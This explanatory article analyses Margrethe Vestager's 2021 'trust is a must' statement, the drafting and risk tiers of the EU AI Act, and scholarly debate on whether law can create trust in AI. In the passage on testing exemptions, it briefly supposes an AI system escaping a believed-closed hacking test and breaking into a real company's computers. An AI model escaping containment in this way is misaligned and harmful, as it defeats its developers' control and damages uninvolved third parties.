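# Margrethe Vestager's "On artificial intelligence, trust is a must, not a nice to have"

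## What did Vestager say, and where did she say it?

"On Artificial Intelligence, trust is a must, not a nice to have" is the opening sentence of a statement by Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician who was then an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). The Commission published the statement on 21 April 2021, the day it proposed the law now known as the AI Act, in the press release *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), reference number IP/21/1682. It repeated the statement word for word on its digital-policy website and in *Daily News 21 / 04 / 2021* (2021), a bulletin for journalists.

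The release takes its title from the name of Vestager's post. She had been Executive Vice-President for "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age" since December 2019 and was also the commissioner for competition, according to the biographical note beneath her later article, *Understanding Europe's approach to AI*. The digital post gave her oversight of the AI proposal.

When Vestager spoke of "these landmark rules" in April 2021, she meant a draft. The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each amend the draft and must then agree on a single text. They reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission announced in *Entrée en vigueur du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). The Act is a regulation, so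 it applies directly in every member state without further national legislation. Vestager's paragraph describes the draft before Parliament and Council amended it, not the law in force.

### The paragraph, claim by claim

In the first sentence, Vestager used an idiom from product planning, where teams separate the features a product must have from those that would be nice to have. She called trust a must, but did not say there who has to trust whom or what the trust is necessary for.

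In her second sentence, Vestager said that the EU is "spearheading the development of new global norms" to ensure that "AI can be trusted". That last phrase can mean that people are able and willing to rely on an AI system, which is trust, or that the system deserves their reliance, which is trustworthiness. A system can have either without the other. The obligations that the Commission listed later in the release, such as documentation, logging and human oversight, concern trustworthiness directly and trust only indirectly. The Commission nevertheless promised both trustworthiness, in a "global hub for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", and trust, in a regulation that "will make sure that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

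The EU legislates only for its own market, but Kahn (2021), in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact*, an article for Fortune, explained how its rules might become global norms. They would cover any AI system whose decisions affect an EU citizen, in a market of 450 million people. Many companies would find it impractical to keep a separate system for Europe, so they might build to the European standard everywhere. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor who wrote a book on this mechanism, *The Brussels Effect*, was more cautious than Vestager, who spoke of the global norms in the present tense. Bradford told Kahn that there would likely be "instances where this will be the global standard".

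In her third sentence, Vestager said that by setting the standards, the EU could "pave the way to ethical technology worldwide" while staying competitive. She didn't explain how it would stay competitive, but Bradford's remarks to Kahn suggest a reason. Bradford said the Commission wanted the law to have a global effect and didn't want European companies to be at a disadvantage against American and Chinese ones. The requirements need not put European firms at a disadvantage, but only if foreign rivals have to meet them too. In the same article, Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that large US technology companies fund indirectly, predicted that the law would make Europe "fall even further behind the United States and China". Christian Borggreen of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, welcomed the general approach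 but warned that "regulation alone will not make the EU a leader in AI". Vestager's sentence is best read as a statement of what the Commission hoped for.

In the last sentence, Vestager calls the rules "future-proof and innovation-friendly". Elsewhere in the release, the Commission used "future-proof" for its definition of AI, which it wanted to hold as the technology changed. Nobody could check in 2021 whether it would, but the release mentions chatbots only as systems whose users should know that they are dealing with a machine. For "innovation-friendly", the Commission could point to its plan for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out new systems, and to the many uses, such as spam filters, on which it proposed no new duties.

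Vestager then said that the rules would intervene only "where strictly needed", that is, "when the safety and fundamental rights of EU citizens are at stake". This describes the strictest obligations fairly well but fits the others only loosely. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot would apply even to software that helps someone book a ticket, an example Vestager gave that day, which poses little obvious threat to safety or fundamental rights. "EU citizens" is also too narrow, because the Commission's list of high-risk uses includes migration, asylum and border control, which affect many people who are not EU citizens.

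Directly below Vestager's paragraph is a statement by Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, who supported the initiative. It opens in much the same rhythm as hers ("AI is a means, not an end") but focuses on what the technology can do. Breton said AI had existed for decades and had gained new abilities from computing power. He listed the fields where he saw "immense potential", from health to cyber security, and gave the risks one short sentence. He said the proposals aimed to make Europe a hub of excellence "from the lab to the market", keep AI within European "values and rules", and harness it for industry. He did not use the word "trust". The release's title includes both "excellence" and "trust", and Breton more or less covered the first and Vestager the second, so her line alone conveys only half of the Commission's message that day.

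### The press-conference speech

Vestager also presented the proposal in person. The press photograph in Human Rights Watch's *EU Media Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows her beside Breton at a media conference in Brussels on 21 April, after the commissioners' weekly meeting. The published text of her speech there does not include the line about trust.

In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, Vestager used the word "trust" six times, not counting "trustworthy", and argued at length that Europe would get the full benefit of AI only if people trusted that its risks were under control. She came closest to the famous sentence near the end, where she said that the legal framework shapes "the trust we must build" if people and businesses are to embrace AI. Both versions call trust a must, but the speech also says that it is needed for the use of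 AI to spread. The press release leaves this out, which makes its sentence vaguer, though it works better as a slogan.

The other three sentences of the paragraph are also missing from the speech. Vestager did not refer in those words to global norms, ethical technology worldwide or the EU's competitiveness. She did want Europe to become "a global leader in trustworthy AI", but that is an ambition for European industry and implies nothing about the rules other countries adopt. The speech also includes details missing from the release, such as fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's yearly global turnover for prohibited practices. Where the two texts overlap, they differ in some details. For example, Vestager counted five obligations for high-risk systems, while the release lists seven. Most likely, different people drafted the two texts, or the same people drafted them for different readers.

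The written documents from 2021 cannot show whether Vestager also spoke the sentence aloud. She may have added it to her prepared text at the lectern or used it in reply to a journalist. A recording could settle the question, and one may exist, since the Commission's audiovisual service has published press conferences in full, including one that Vestager gave with her colleague Valdis Dombrovskis in January 2024 (European Commission, 2024). The press release introduces the quotation with "said", but press offices conventionally use that word for written statements too. Staff commonly draft such statements and the official approves them. The words are Vestager's in the sense that they went out under her name, and it is safest to attribute them to a statement in a press release.

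### Reports, variants and translations

Journalists mostly followed the convention, which hid the difference between written and spoken statements. The news site EUbusiness, in *New EU legal framework for AI sets standards for trust* (2021), attributed the line to her with "said". Kahn left it out and instead quoted the sentence about ethical technology, followed by "she said", though that sentence is not in the speech text either. He seems to have worked at least partly from advance documents. His article gives the maximum fine as €20 million or 4 per cent of global sales, whichever is larger. These figures differ from Vestager's 6 per cent but match those that ActuIA (2021), a French publication on AI, had found in press reports of a leaked draft the week before.

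Other outlets drew on the presentation. Euronews ran the headline "Higher risk, stricter rules", which is close to a phrase in the speech and unrelated to the sentence about trust. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported in *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence* that the Commission had emphasised citizens' trust at the presentation, which fits the speech and the release equally well.

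The ALDE Party (2021), the European party of liberals, went further. Its page on the proposal quotes the last three of the paragraph's four sentences and adds that Vestager said them "in the presentation of the proposal". The published speech does not support this if "presentation" means the press conference, but a generous reader could take the word to mean the whole launch, including the press release. The page also reproduces Vestager's tweet from the next day, which begins "We want to use technology more!" and says that people therefore need to trust it. The tweet is more useful evidence of what she meant than the slogan, because it states the purpose that the slogan leaves out.

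The Commission printed "nice to have" without hyphens, so "nice-to-have" departs from the original, though it follows common English usage and keeps the meaning. Shortening the sentence to "Trust is a must" removes both the subject, AI, and the contrast with an optional extra. On the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the European Commission's release appears with an ellipsis in place of the two commissioners' statements, including this one.

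The idiom has no neat equivalent in several languages, so translators had more trouble with it. In the official Dutch release, the European Commission's *Een Europa dat klaar is voor het digitale tijdperk* (2021), trust is "een must, geen luxe" ("a must, not a luxury"). This changes the meaning slightly, because a luxury is expensive as well as optional. Dutch readers may well take the phrase as an answer to people who think Europe cannot afford its scruples. The Dutch version also adds "slechts" ("only") to the last sentence, so that the EU acts *only* where strictly necessary, which the English implies but does not state.

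Some of these versions were then translated back into English. PONT Data&Privacy's *European Commission publishes official proposal for AI regulation* (2021), on a Dutch site for privacy professionals, credits its text to the Commission and quotes Vestager as calling trust "a must, not a luxury". ActuIA's English page, which its editors translated from their own French article, has "not a luxury but an absolute necessity". This suggests that the French version also used "luxury", but reversed the order of the sentence and strengthened "must". The business magazine Silicon Luxembourg printed "a must and not an accessory" without naming a source for the wording, which may have been translated back from German. All three pages put the words in quotation marks, but none uses the sentence the Commission published in English.

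*O Europă pregătită pentru era digitală*, a Romanian page on the European Commission's website that is marked as a machine translation, gives another variant. It calls trust "o necesitate, nu o dorință" (a necessity, not a wish). This variant does change the meaning, because a nice-to-have is something people can do without rather than something they want and may not get.

The translations also differ on the second sentence, which can be read two ways in English. In the Dutch version, the new norms are to ensure that *everyone can trust* AI, which is a claim about people. In the Romanian version and the English ones from ActuIA and Silicon Luxembourg, they are to ensure that AI *is trustworthy*, which is a claim about the technology. A law could make AI trustworthy and still not ensure that everyone can trust it.

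## Why did the Commission put trust first, and how were the rules meant to create it?

Vestager's sentence summarized an argument that the Commission had been developing since 2018. The Commission reasoned that Europeans would benefit from AI only if they used it, and would use it only if they trusted it, so a law that made AI trustworthy would also spread its use. Trust was therefore the first step in the argument, although the Commission's documents usually discussed investment before trust.

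### From strategy to White Paper, 2018 to 2020

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the strategy that began this work, set three aims: to raise investment and spread the use of AI, to prepare workers for the changes, and to provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. It called for "an environment of trust and accountability" only under the third aim. The Commission promised ethics guidelines and, if necessary, a review of existing laws, but it did not propose a law on AI.

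The strategy also suggests why trust appealed to the Commission. It put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. European firms were also slow to adopt digital tools. In 2017, only a tenth of small and medium-sized enterprises used big data analytics. Europe could not quickly close the investment gap, but it had strong laws. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was about to take effect. The Commission called it a major step for building trust and saw a "competitive edge" in the EU's approach. It hoped trust would bring AI more customers at home and give European firms a selling point against richer rivals.

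The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group to define trustworthy AI. The group received more than 500 comments on a draft and presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019. In the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group broke this down into seven requirements:

- human control over the system
- safety and technical reliability
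- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the results

The guidelines were voluntary. Davies (2019), in *Europe unveils its own attempt to address ethical AI*, called them "not much more than a theoretical playbook", but expected future legislation to build on them. The 2021 proposal largely did so, turning most of the seven requirements into obligations on high-risk systems, though the Commission left environmental wellbeing to voluntary codes.

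The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper on the guidelines, warned that unreflective use of AI would make citizens reluctant to accept it. Andrus Ansip, the Estonian commissioner who then held the digital portfolio, made a similar point in remarks that European Interest printed. He said the ethical dimension of AI "is not a luxury feature or an add-on" and that society can fully benefit from technology only with trust.

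Ansip had drawn the same contrast between something essential and an optional extra two years before Vestager. He applied it to ethics and she applied it to trust, but he moved from ethics to trust within two sentences. Whoever drafted her statement may or may not have remembered his. The Dutch translators later rendered her "nice to have" as "luxury", the word Ansip had used, perhaps by chance.

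Vestager discussed trust in AI in October 2019, when members of the European Parliament questioned her before she took the digital post. In an exchange reproduced in *Hearing of Margrethe Vestager* (Geese, 2019), Alexandra Geese, a German Green member, asked how the planned legislation would keep algorithms from discriminating. Vestager set a condition for AI more than she promoted it. She said she would usually say "you can have your AI when I have a gender-balanced society", because an AI system is no better than its data and could cement existing inequalities. She called bias a core question for any framework "that will allow us to trust the technology".

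At the same hearing, she promised AI rules within her first 100 days, according to Science Business's *Vestager promises Europe will go its own way on artificial intelligence rules* (2019). In its summary of the story, Competition Policy International also quoted her promise to be "very careful not to over-regulate".

The Commission took office on 1 December 2019 and kept to the 100 days, but it published a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), rather than a law. Much of the later argument rests on the White Paper's claim that lack of trust is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission did not call it the main factor, and it named lack of investment and lack of skills in the same sentence. It cited no evidence there. Elsewhere in the White Paper it went further, calling trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for uptake and predicting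 that a clear regulatory framework would build trust and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

The Commission wanted to encourage uptake, but it also called the ecosystem of trust, its name for the regulatory half of the policy, "a policy objective in itself". It moved beyond guidelines partly because feedback from more than 350 organisations that had tried out the expert group's checklist showed that existing laws in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

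Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the White Paper on 19 February 2020. In *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* (von der Leyen, 2020), she wanted citizens to trust the new technology and its applications to "deserve the trust of our citizens". She thus separated trust from trustworthiness, a distinction Vestager's later slogan does not make. She modelled the law on the rules for cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys, so makers would have to have high-risk AI tested and certified before selling it.

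Large technology companies did not object to the general idea. Drozdiak's *Europe's Tech Czar Says Strict Rules Will Build Public Trust in AI*, a Bloomberg report from early in the pandemic, observed that Vestager had stressed fairness as competition commissioner and now stressed trust, which met less pushback. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that regulation would help create trust and benefit everyone, "including us in the long term". Facebook was facing privacy and antitrust investigations at the time, so he had his own reasons to welcome a policy that promised to restore users' confidence.

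### The argument in five steps

By April 2021 the Commission's reasoning had roughly this form:

1. Europe gets the benefits of AI only if people and organisations use it.
2. They will use it only if they trust it.
3. They will trust it only if its risks are under control.
4. Binding rules can bring those risks under control.
5. So binding rules will increase the use of AI.

In her press-conference speech, Vestager pointed to benefits that depend on people using AI: better medical diagnoses, less waste on farms, and the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that introduces the draft law, the European Commission likewise said it aimed to give people "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions" and to encourage businesses to develop them.

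The European Commission offered less support for the claim that distrust holds people back. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) listed six problems that the law should address, including "potentially slower uptake" for lack of trust. "Potentially" is weaker than the White Paper's "a main factor", and much weaker than Vestager's "a must".

Vestager's speech is more precise than the slogan about how trust relates to risk. She said people must trust that "we can mitigate the associated risks". This is confidence in the people and institutions that control AI, and someone could have it while remaining suspicious of the software. In a tweet the next day, which the ALDE Party reproduced, she similarly wrote that where technology is risky, "we get to those risks and deal with it".

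Officials considered a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, and mandatory requirements for every AI application. They chose mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes for the rest, which they thought would give proportionate protection at the lowest cost. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk AI, but the European Commission acknowledged that citizens and civil society groups were more likely to disagree. This complicates the argument that the rules would create trust, because citizens were among the people whose trust the law was supposed to win.

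The conclusion appears most plainly in *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a policy paper that accompanied the proposal. In it, the European Commission wrote that the legislation should foster uptake across Europe and boost competitiveness "by earning people's trust". In this context, Vestager was arguing that trust is a must because the goal is for AI to be widely used, though her line could easily be read on its own as a warning against AI.

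The conclusion does not quite follow from the five steps. Even if people use AI only when they trust it, trust alone may not lead them to use it. A small manufacturer, for example, may trust AI but lack the money and staff to install it. The Commission tried to address this with its investment plan, which aimed for €20 billion a year from public and private sources. The rules would also add costs, which discourage use. Officials put the total cost of compliance at €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, with perhaps another 2–5 per cent for verification. They expected high-risk systems to make up 5–15 per cent of all AI applications.

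The Commission had no figure to set against these costs for the benefit that mattered most to Vestager's argument. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020. Among other things, it told officials to "make clear what success would look like" and to choose indicators for measuring it. The Board approved a revised draft in 2021. In the tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), officials estimated compliance costs in euros per application, but listed both higher trust and higher uptake as "not directly quantifiable". According to a note, they could in theory calculate such benefits with much more data or a large number of assumptions. Vestager's argument may still be right, but the Commission legislated on it as a plausible hypothesis.

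### Four tiers of risk

If rules cost money and only some uses of AI are dangerous, it makes sense to aim the rules at those uses. Vestager said the law would focus on "how AI is used, and what for" rather than on the technology itself. She described a pyramid with most applications at the broad base and a few banned ones at the top. The German Data Ethics Commission had already called for a similar system with five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, as the European Commission noted in the White Paper.

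| Tier | Vestager's examples | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; factory software that reduces waste | No new duties |
| Limited risk | A chatbot that helps someone book a ticket or find a shop | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| High risk | Software that screens job applicants or decides who deserves a mortgage; software in medical devices and self-driving cars | Makers must meet set obligations before sale |
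| Unacceptable risk | A talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous; social scoring | Ban |

Self-driving cars were a poor example. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the European Commission explained in the memorandum that the proposal would not apply to them directly. Legislators would only have to take the proposal's requirements into account when making new rules under those laws.

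For high-risk systems, Vestager listed five obligations. Makers must use high-quality data to avoid biased results, document how the system works so that authorities can check it, and give users the information they need to operate it properly. They must also ensure human oversight and meet high standards of cybersecurity and accuracy. The European Commission added two more in its press release: a process for assessing and reducing risks, and logs of the system's activity for tracing how it reached a result.

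National authorities would enforce the rules and could take unsafe products off the market. A firm that broke one of the bans could be fined up to 6 per cent of its yearly global sales, or €60 million for a firm with sales of €1 billion. The draft regulation set the same maximum for high-risk systems built on inadequate data, and 4 per cent for most other breaches. Parliament and the Council later raised the top rate to 7 per cent.

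Remote biometric identification, which screens many people at once to pick out individuals by their faces or other bodily features, fell into two tiers. Vestager had no objection to a traveller showing a face or fingerprint at a border check, but she regarded all *remote* identification as high-risk, with stricter rules than other systems in that tier. She also said that "there is no room for mass surveillance in our society" and that police use of remote identification in real time in public places should be prohibited in principle.

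The prohibition had exceptions. Vestager mentioned searching for a missing child, and the European Commission also listed preventing a specific and imminent terrorist threat and finding suspects of serious crimes. A judge or another independent body would have to authorise each use and limit how long it lasted, the area it covered and the databases searched. So the same camera software could be lawful or unlawful depending on who ran it, where and when.

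### A CV sorter and a spam filter

A program that ranks job applications and a spam filter may work in much the same way, since each reads a text and predicts which category it belongs in. Under the Commission's proposal, though, their makers would have very different obligations.

The maker of the CV sorter has to start with the data. A system trained on the past decisions of a firm that mostly hired men may learn to prefer men, the danger Vestager described at her hearing. The maker must look for such patterns and reduce the risk, write technical documentation, build in logging, and test accuracy and security. It must design the product so that a recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking, and it must explain the system's limits to the employer. Then it must verify that the product meets the requirements. The draft let makers of CV sorters do this check themselves, which fell short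 of the testing and certification von der Leyen had promised.

Officials estimated that compliance would initially cost €6,000–7,000 per application, plus €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs and €3,000–7,500 for verification. According to the European Commission, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board complained that officials had not justified these figures clearly or given their sources. The Board also could not tell whether the costs would keep small firms out of the market.

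The proposal gives the maker of the spam filter no new duties. Consumer and data protection law still apply, and the company may sign up to a voluntary code. Yet a spam filter can make someone miss out on a job by hiding their application from the recruiter. The proposal does not account for this because, as the European Commission explained, it classifies a system by its intended purpose and by how severe and likely the harm is. A CV sorter is meant to decide who gets an interview, whereas a spam filter does so only by accident.

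In this example, the obligations most directly serve the employer's trust, because the "user" who must receive clear information under the draft is the employer who runs the software. The applicant has more to fear from the software, but she is protected mainly by better data and oversight that she will never see. Parliament and the Council later added a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The adopted law still lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows.

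### How future-proof were the rules?

The recruiter might instead paste the applications into a general chatbot, which can also filter email, book tickets and write poems. By the logic of the 2021 tiers, the chatbot is limited-risk as a chatbot but high-risk when used to assess applicants, and the company that built the underlying model intended no particular use.

To prepare for new technology, the Commission wanted a definition of AI broad enough to include techniques not yet invented, and a list of high-risk uses that it could extend. But it could add uses only "within certain predefined areas", such as employment or law enforcement. This works for a new kind of hiring software but not for a model that can serve almost any purpose, because the risk tiers classify AI by its use and such a model has no single use.

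Parliament and the Council were still working on the draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

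That threshold measures the technology and is indifferent to its use, so the legislators gave up part of the principle that Vestager had announced in 2021. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as reported by Euronews (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

The list of bans has also grown, from four in the proposal to nine. According to the European Commission, the latest addition covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, including "nudification" apps. It takes effect in December 2026 and required an amending law, the AI Omnibus. "Future-proof" fairly described the definition of AI and the method for updating high-risk uses, but it was too generous for the proposal as a whole, because classification by use needed a second system alongside it before the law was in force.

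The Act is also weak on testing before release, because most of its duties apply only once a product is put on the market, and earlier research, testing and development are exempt. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

But a developer might test an AI system's hacking skills in an environment it believes is closed, only for the system to get out and break into a real company's computers. The developer never meant to test in the real world, so it is hard to say whether this counts as real-world testing. The difficulty goes back to von der Leyen's comparison with cars and toys. A manufacturer can crash a new car in a laboratory without endangering anyone outside, but an AI system like this could harm outsiders during the test.

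## Can a law make people trust AI, and does trust make them use it?

Suppose a bank's lending software is fair and seldom makes mistakes, but some customers avoid it because banks once refused their parents mortgages on account of race. These customers distrust software that is trustworthy. Another customer trusts a chatbot that makes up its figures, and she invests her savings on its advice. Rules on accuracy might fix the chatbot, but they would do little to gain the trust of the bank's customers, because the lending software is already accurate.

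A law can directly affect only how trustworthy AI is. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that institutions can enforce trustworthiness through contracts, audits and penalties, but nobody can produce trust on command. Making a system more trustworthy can still raise trust if people notice. The researchers think signalling trustworthiness is the most promising way to win the initial trust that wider use requires, but they doubt that the AI Act can do this alone.

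### Is an acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

The 2021 proposal required the remaining risks of a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Developers would show this in a conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale. The Commission expected this assessment to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Laux and colleagues object that a system is not trustworthy just because experts find its risks acceptable. The experts give a yes or no answer before anyone has used the product, but whether it deserves trust also depends on what happens later, including how a public office uses it and whether anyone independent can hold that office to account.

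Studies of risk find that people who trust the institutions managing a technology tend to accept its risks, but it is unclear whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. If people accept a risk because they trust the regulator, they must trust the AI Act before it can make them trust AI. If they trust the regulator because they already like the technology, the Act matters less than how well AI performs.

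It is also unclear whether people should trust those who check AI systems. Under the proposal, many developers could assess their own systems. Others would pay a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. The proposal seemed to let these developers choose the body, so one that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient.

In the Commission's defence, "trustworthy" can have a legal meaning that differs from the everyday one. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, read the proposal as defining trustworthiness as the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They compare this to the social institutions that let strangers rely on one another. A lift passenger, for example, relies on engineers and inspectors she will never meet to judge whether the remaining risk of a fall is acceptable. A legal definition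 also stops firms from picking whichever ethical code suits them and calling their products trustworthy.

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, add that nobody has time to investigate everything they rely on, so people need proxies for trustworthiness. The Act's requirements provide some, and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, makes them visible. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, explains that developers must keep monitoring a high-risk system after sale, and that an unplanned change can legally make it a new system that needs a new assessment. This might happen if a developer retrained a hospital's triage software overnight.

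This largely answers the complaint that the law settles trustworthiness at the moment of sale, but not the point about cause and effect. People trust lifts partly because they have ridden in them for years without an accident, and very few read the inspection rules first. In *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (2025), by Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, Mehmet Unver warns of a "trust gap" between what developers design systems to be and how the public sees them. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) makes the stronger claim that treating trust as compliance undermines the way people come to trust anything, which is through experience.

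### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a company has removed most of the bias from its CV-sorting program, but the program still ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. Removing the rest would be expensive, so someone has to decide whether the program is good enough to sell.

The Commission's draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this requirement settles very little, because developers could always do more but have to stop somewhere.

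They draw on the history of medical devices, for which EU law already used the phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop adding safety measures. The rule was meant to put safety before cost, but it gave firms a reason to hide their reasoning, and some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

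Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect AI developers to go no further than the "state of the art", which in practice means whatever technical standards bodies and large technology companies do. Industry insiders dominate the standards bodies and have little experience with human rights. Companies can also change their practice for commercial reasons. In January 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

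The two researchers prefer a test of reasonableness, such as the one Parliament proposed in June 2023 during negotiations. They also recommend the "as low as reasonably practicable" test from English safety law, which lets a developer leave out a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This makes the value judgement explicit, but a firm that profits from a system has an incentive to find the burden disproportionate. The researchers therefore want regulators to guide the judgement and affected groups to contribute to it.

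Legitimacy matters to trust here because no calculation can prove to a rejected applicant that the remaining bias was fair to her. She may accept the decision more readily if people who answer to the public helped make it. Laux and colleagues note that the 2021 proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for people like her, about whom a system makes decisions.

### Can anyone trust software?

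Some critics reject the idea of trust in AI altogether. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argues that software is not a peer, and that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that investigators can trace what it did and hold the people behind it responsible.

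Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, was harsher when the group presented its guidelines in 2019. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy, and warned that reliable AI makes an unethical company or government more effective at wrongdoing (article extracts, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*). *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that patients who trust a doctor count on the doctor's goodwill, which a diagnostic program lacks, however accurate it is.

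Ferrario disagrees. He accepts that people can trust AI systems themselves, though he calls this a "non-trivial assumption" of the expert group's guidelines. He uses an account in which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. An AI system deserves trust if it keeps to documented commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness. This definition is workable, but people wrote those commitments, and people have to answer for it when the system breaks one.

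A simpler reply is that people can trust the institutions behind an AI system. Passengers trust a pilot partly because they trust the system that trains pilots and investigates accidents. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) uses this example and concludes that "the institution is part of what we trust". Ho and Caals argue that such trust involves more than good procedures. Patients may distrust a hospital with thorough protocols if they think the staff do not care about them or will ignore the protocols.

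The objection applies less to Vestager's speech than to her slogan, because in the speech she asked people to trust that "we" can mitigate the risks. Much of the Act is also compatible with Bryson's criticism, because she wanted developers to keep logs, document their work and test their products, and the Act requires all of this for high-risk systems.

The reply assumes that trust in institutions carries over to AI, which *Conditional Values* (2026) questions. Some people welcome AI because they think existing institutions are corrupt or biased and that machines would be less so. A promise of official supervision may do little to reassure them.

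### Do rules raise trust?

When researchers ask Europeans what would make them trust AI, many mention the law, though people can be wrong about what would persuade them. In the survey behind *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), respondents put education, laws by national authorities and open communication by providers among the most important measures. In a 2024 Portuguese survey summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), openness and strict rules mattered most for trust in the AI that public bodies use.

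In a Pew Research Center poll in 25 countries, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, though they tended to trust their own countries most (Combs, 2025, *AI anxiety*). The poll measured trust in regulators, so it cannot show whether EU rules make anyone more willing to trust AI.

German results are less encouraging. The polling firm Forsa surveyed a representative sample of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, a technical inspection and certification body with an interest in the subject. According to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, 45 per cent had little confidence in official efforts to control AI's risks, and 23 per cent had none. If better systems raise trust only when people notice the improvement, a law that 72 per cent have never heard of probably didn't reassure them directly. The law could still help if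 it makes AI fail less often.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, reports three experiments on certification labels for trustworthy AI. For the first, the researchers recruited 128 people through social media and direct messages. Their average age was under 28, and 87 of them lived in Germany. Some saw a label and others did not. Across the three experiments, labels raised both trust and the stated intention to use the system. Labels that listed the principles of trustworthy AI worked better than plain ones, and the effect held whether the stakes were high or low.

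This is good evidence that a visible sign of trustworthiness can raise trust, at least among people like the participants. It is weaker evidence that the Act will do so. De Almeida and colleagues describe certification labels as a signal that a third party has confirmed a system's quality, whereas the CE mark on a CV sorter can rest on the developer's own check. People might trust the mark less if they knew this. Participants who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. Since the Act requires the mark only for high-risk systems, products without one could lose trust even though they are harmless.

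The Act's obligations probably differ in their effects. Laux and colleagues searched for research on trust and public-sector AI and found 541 papers, but only nine were empirical studies of what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and none of those had participants from the EU. Human oversight had the most support. In a Japanese experiment by Aoki, more people preferred a care plan made with AI to one made without it when they knew that a human was still involved in the decision.

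The evidence that openness builds trust is weaker. A study by Kennedy and colleagues, also in the review, found that an algorithm's transparency had no strong effect on trust. The United Kingdom required annual reports to Parliament on laboratory animal use, but these seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists. Another study in the review warned that discussing too many hypothetical risks with the public could lower trust. A law that names some products "high-risk" may have the same effect.

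### Does trust raise use?

De Almeida and colleagues found that trust, mainly in a system's competence and reliability, helped to explain why labels made people more willing to use the system. But the researchers controlled only who saw a label, not how much each person trusted the system, so a general impression of quality might have raised both trust and willingness. They also measured whether people intended to use the system, and people do not always do what they intend.

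Yalcin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with US residents, which Laux and colleagues review. Participants trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one and were less willing to bring a case before it, even though they accepted that it might be quicker and cheaper.

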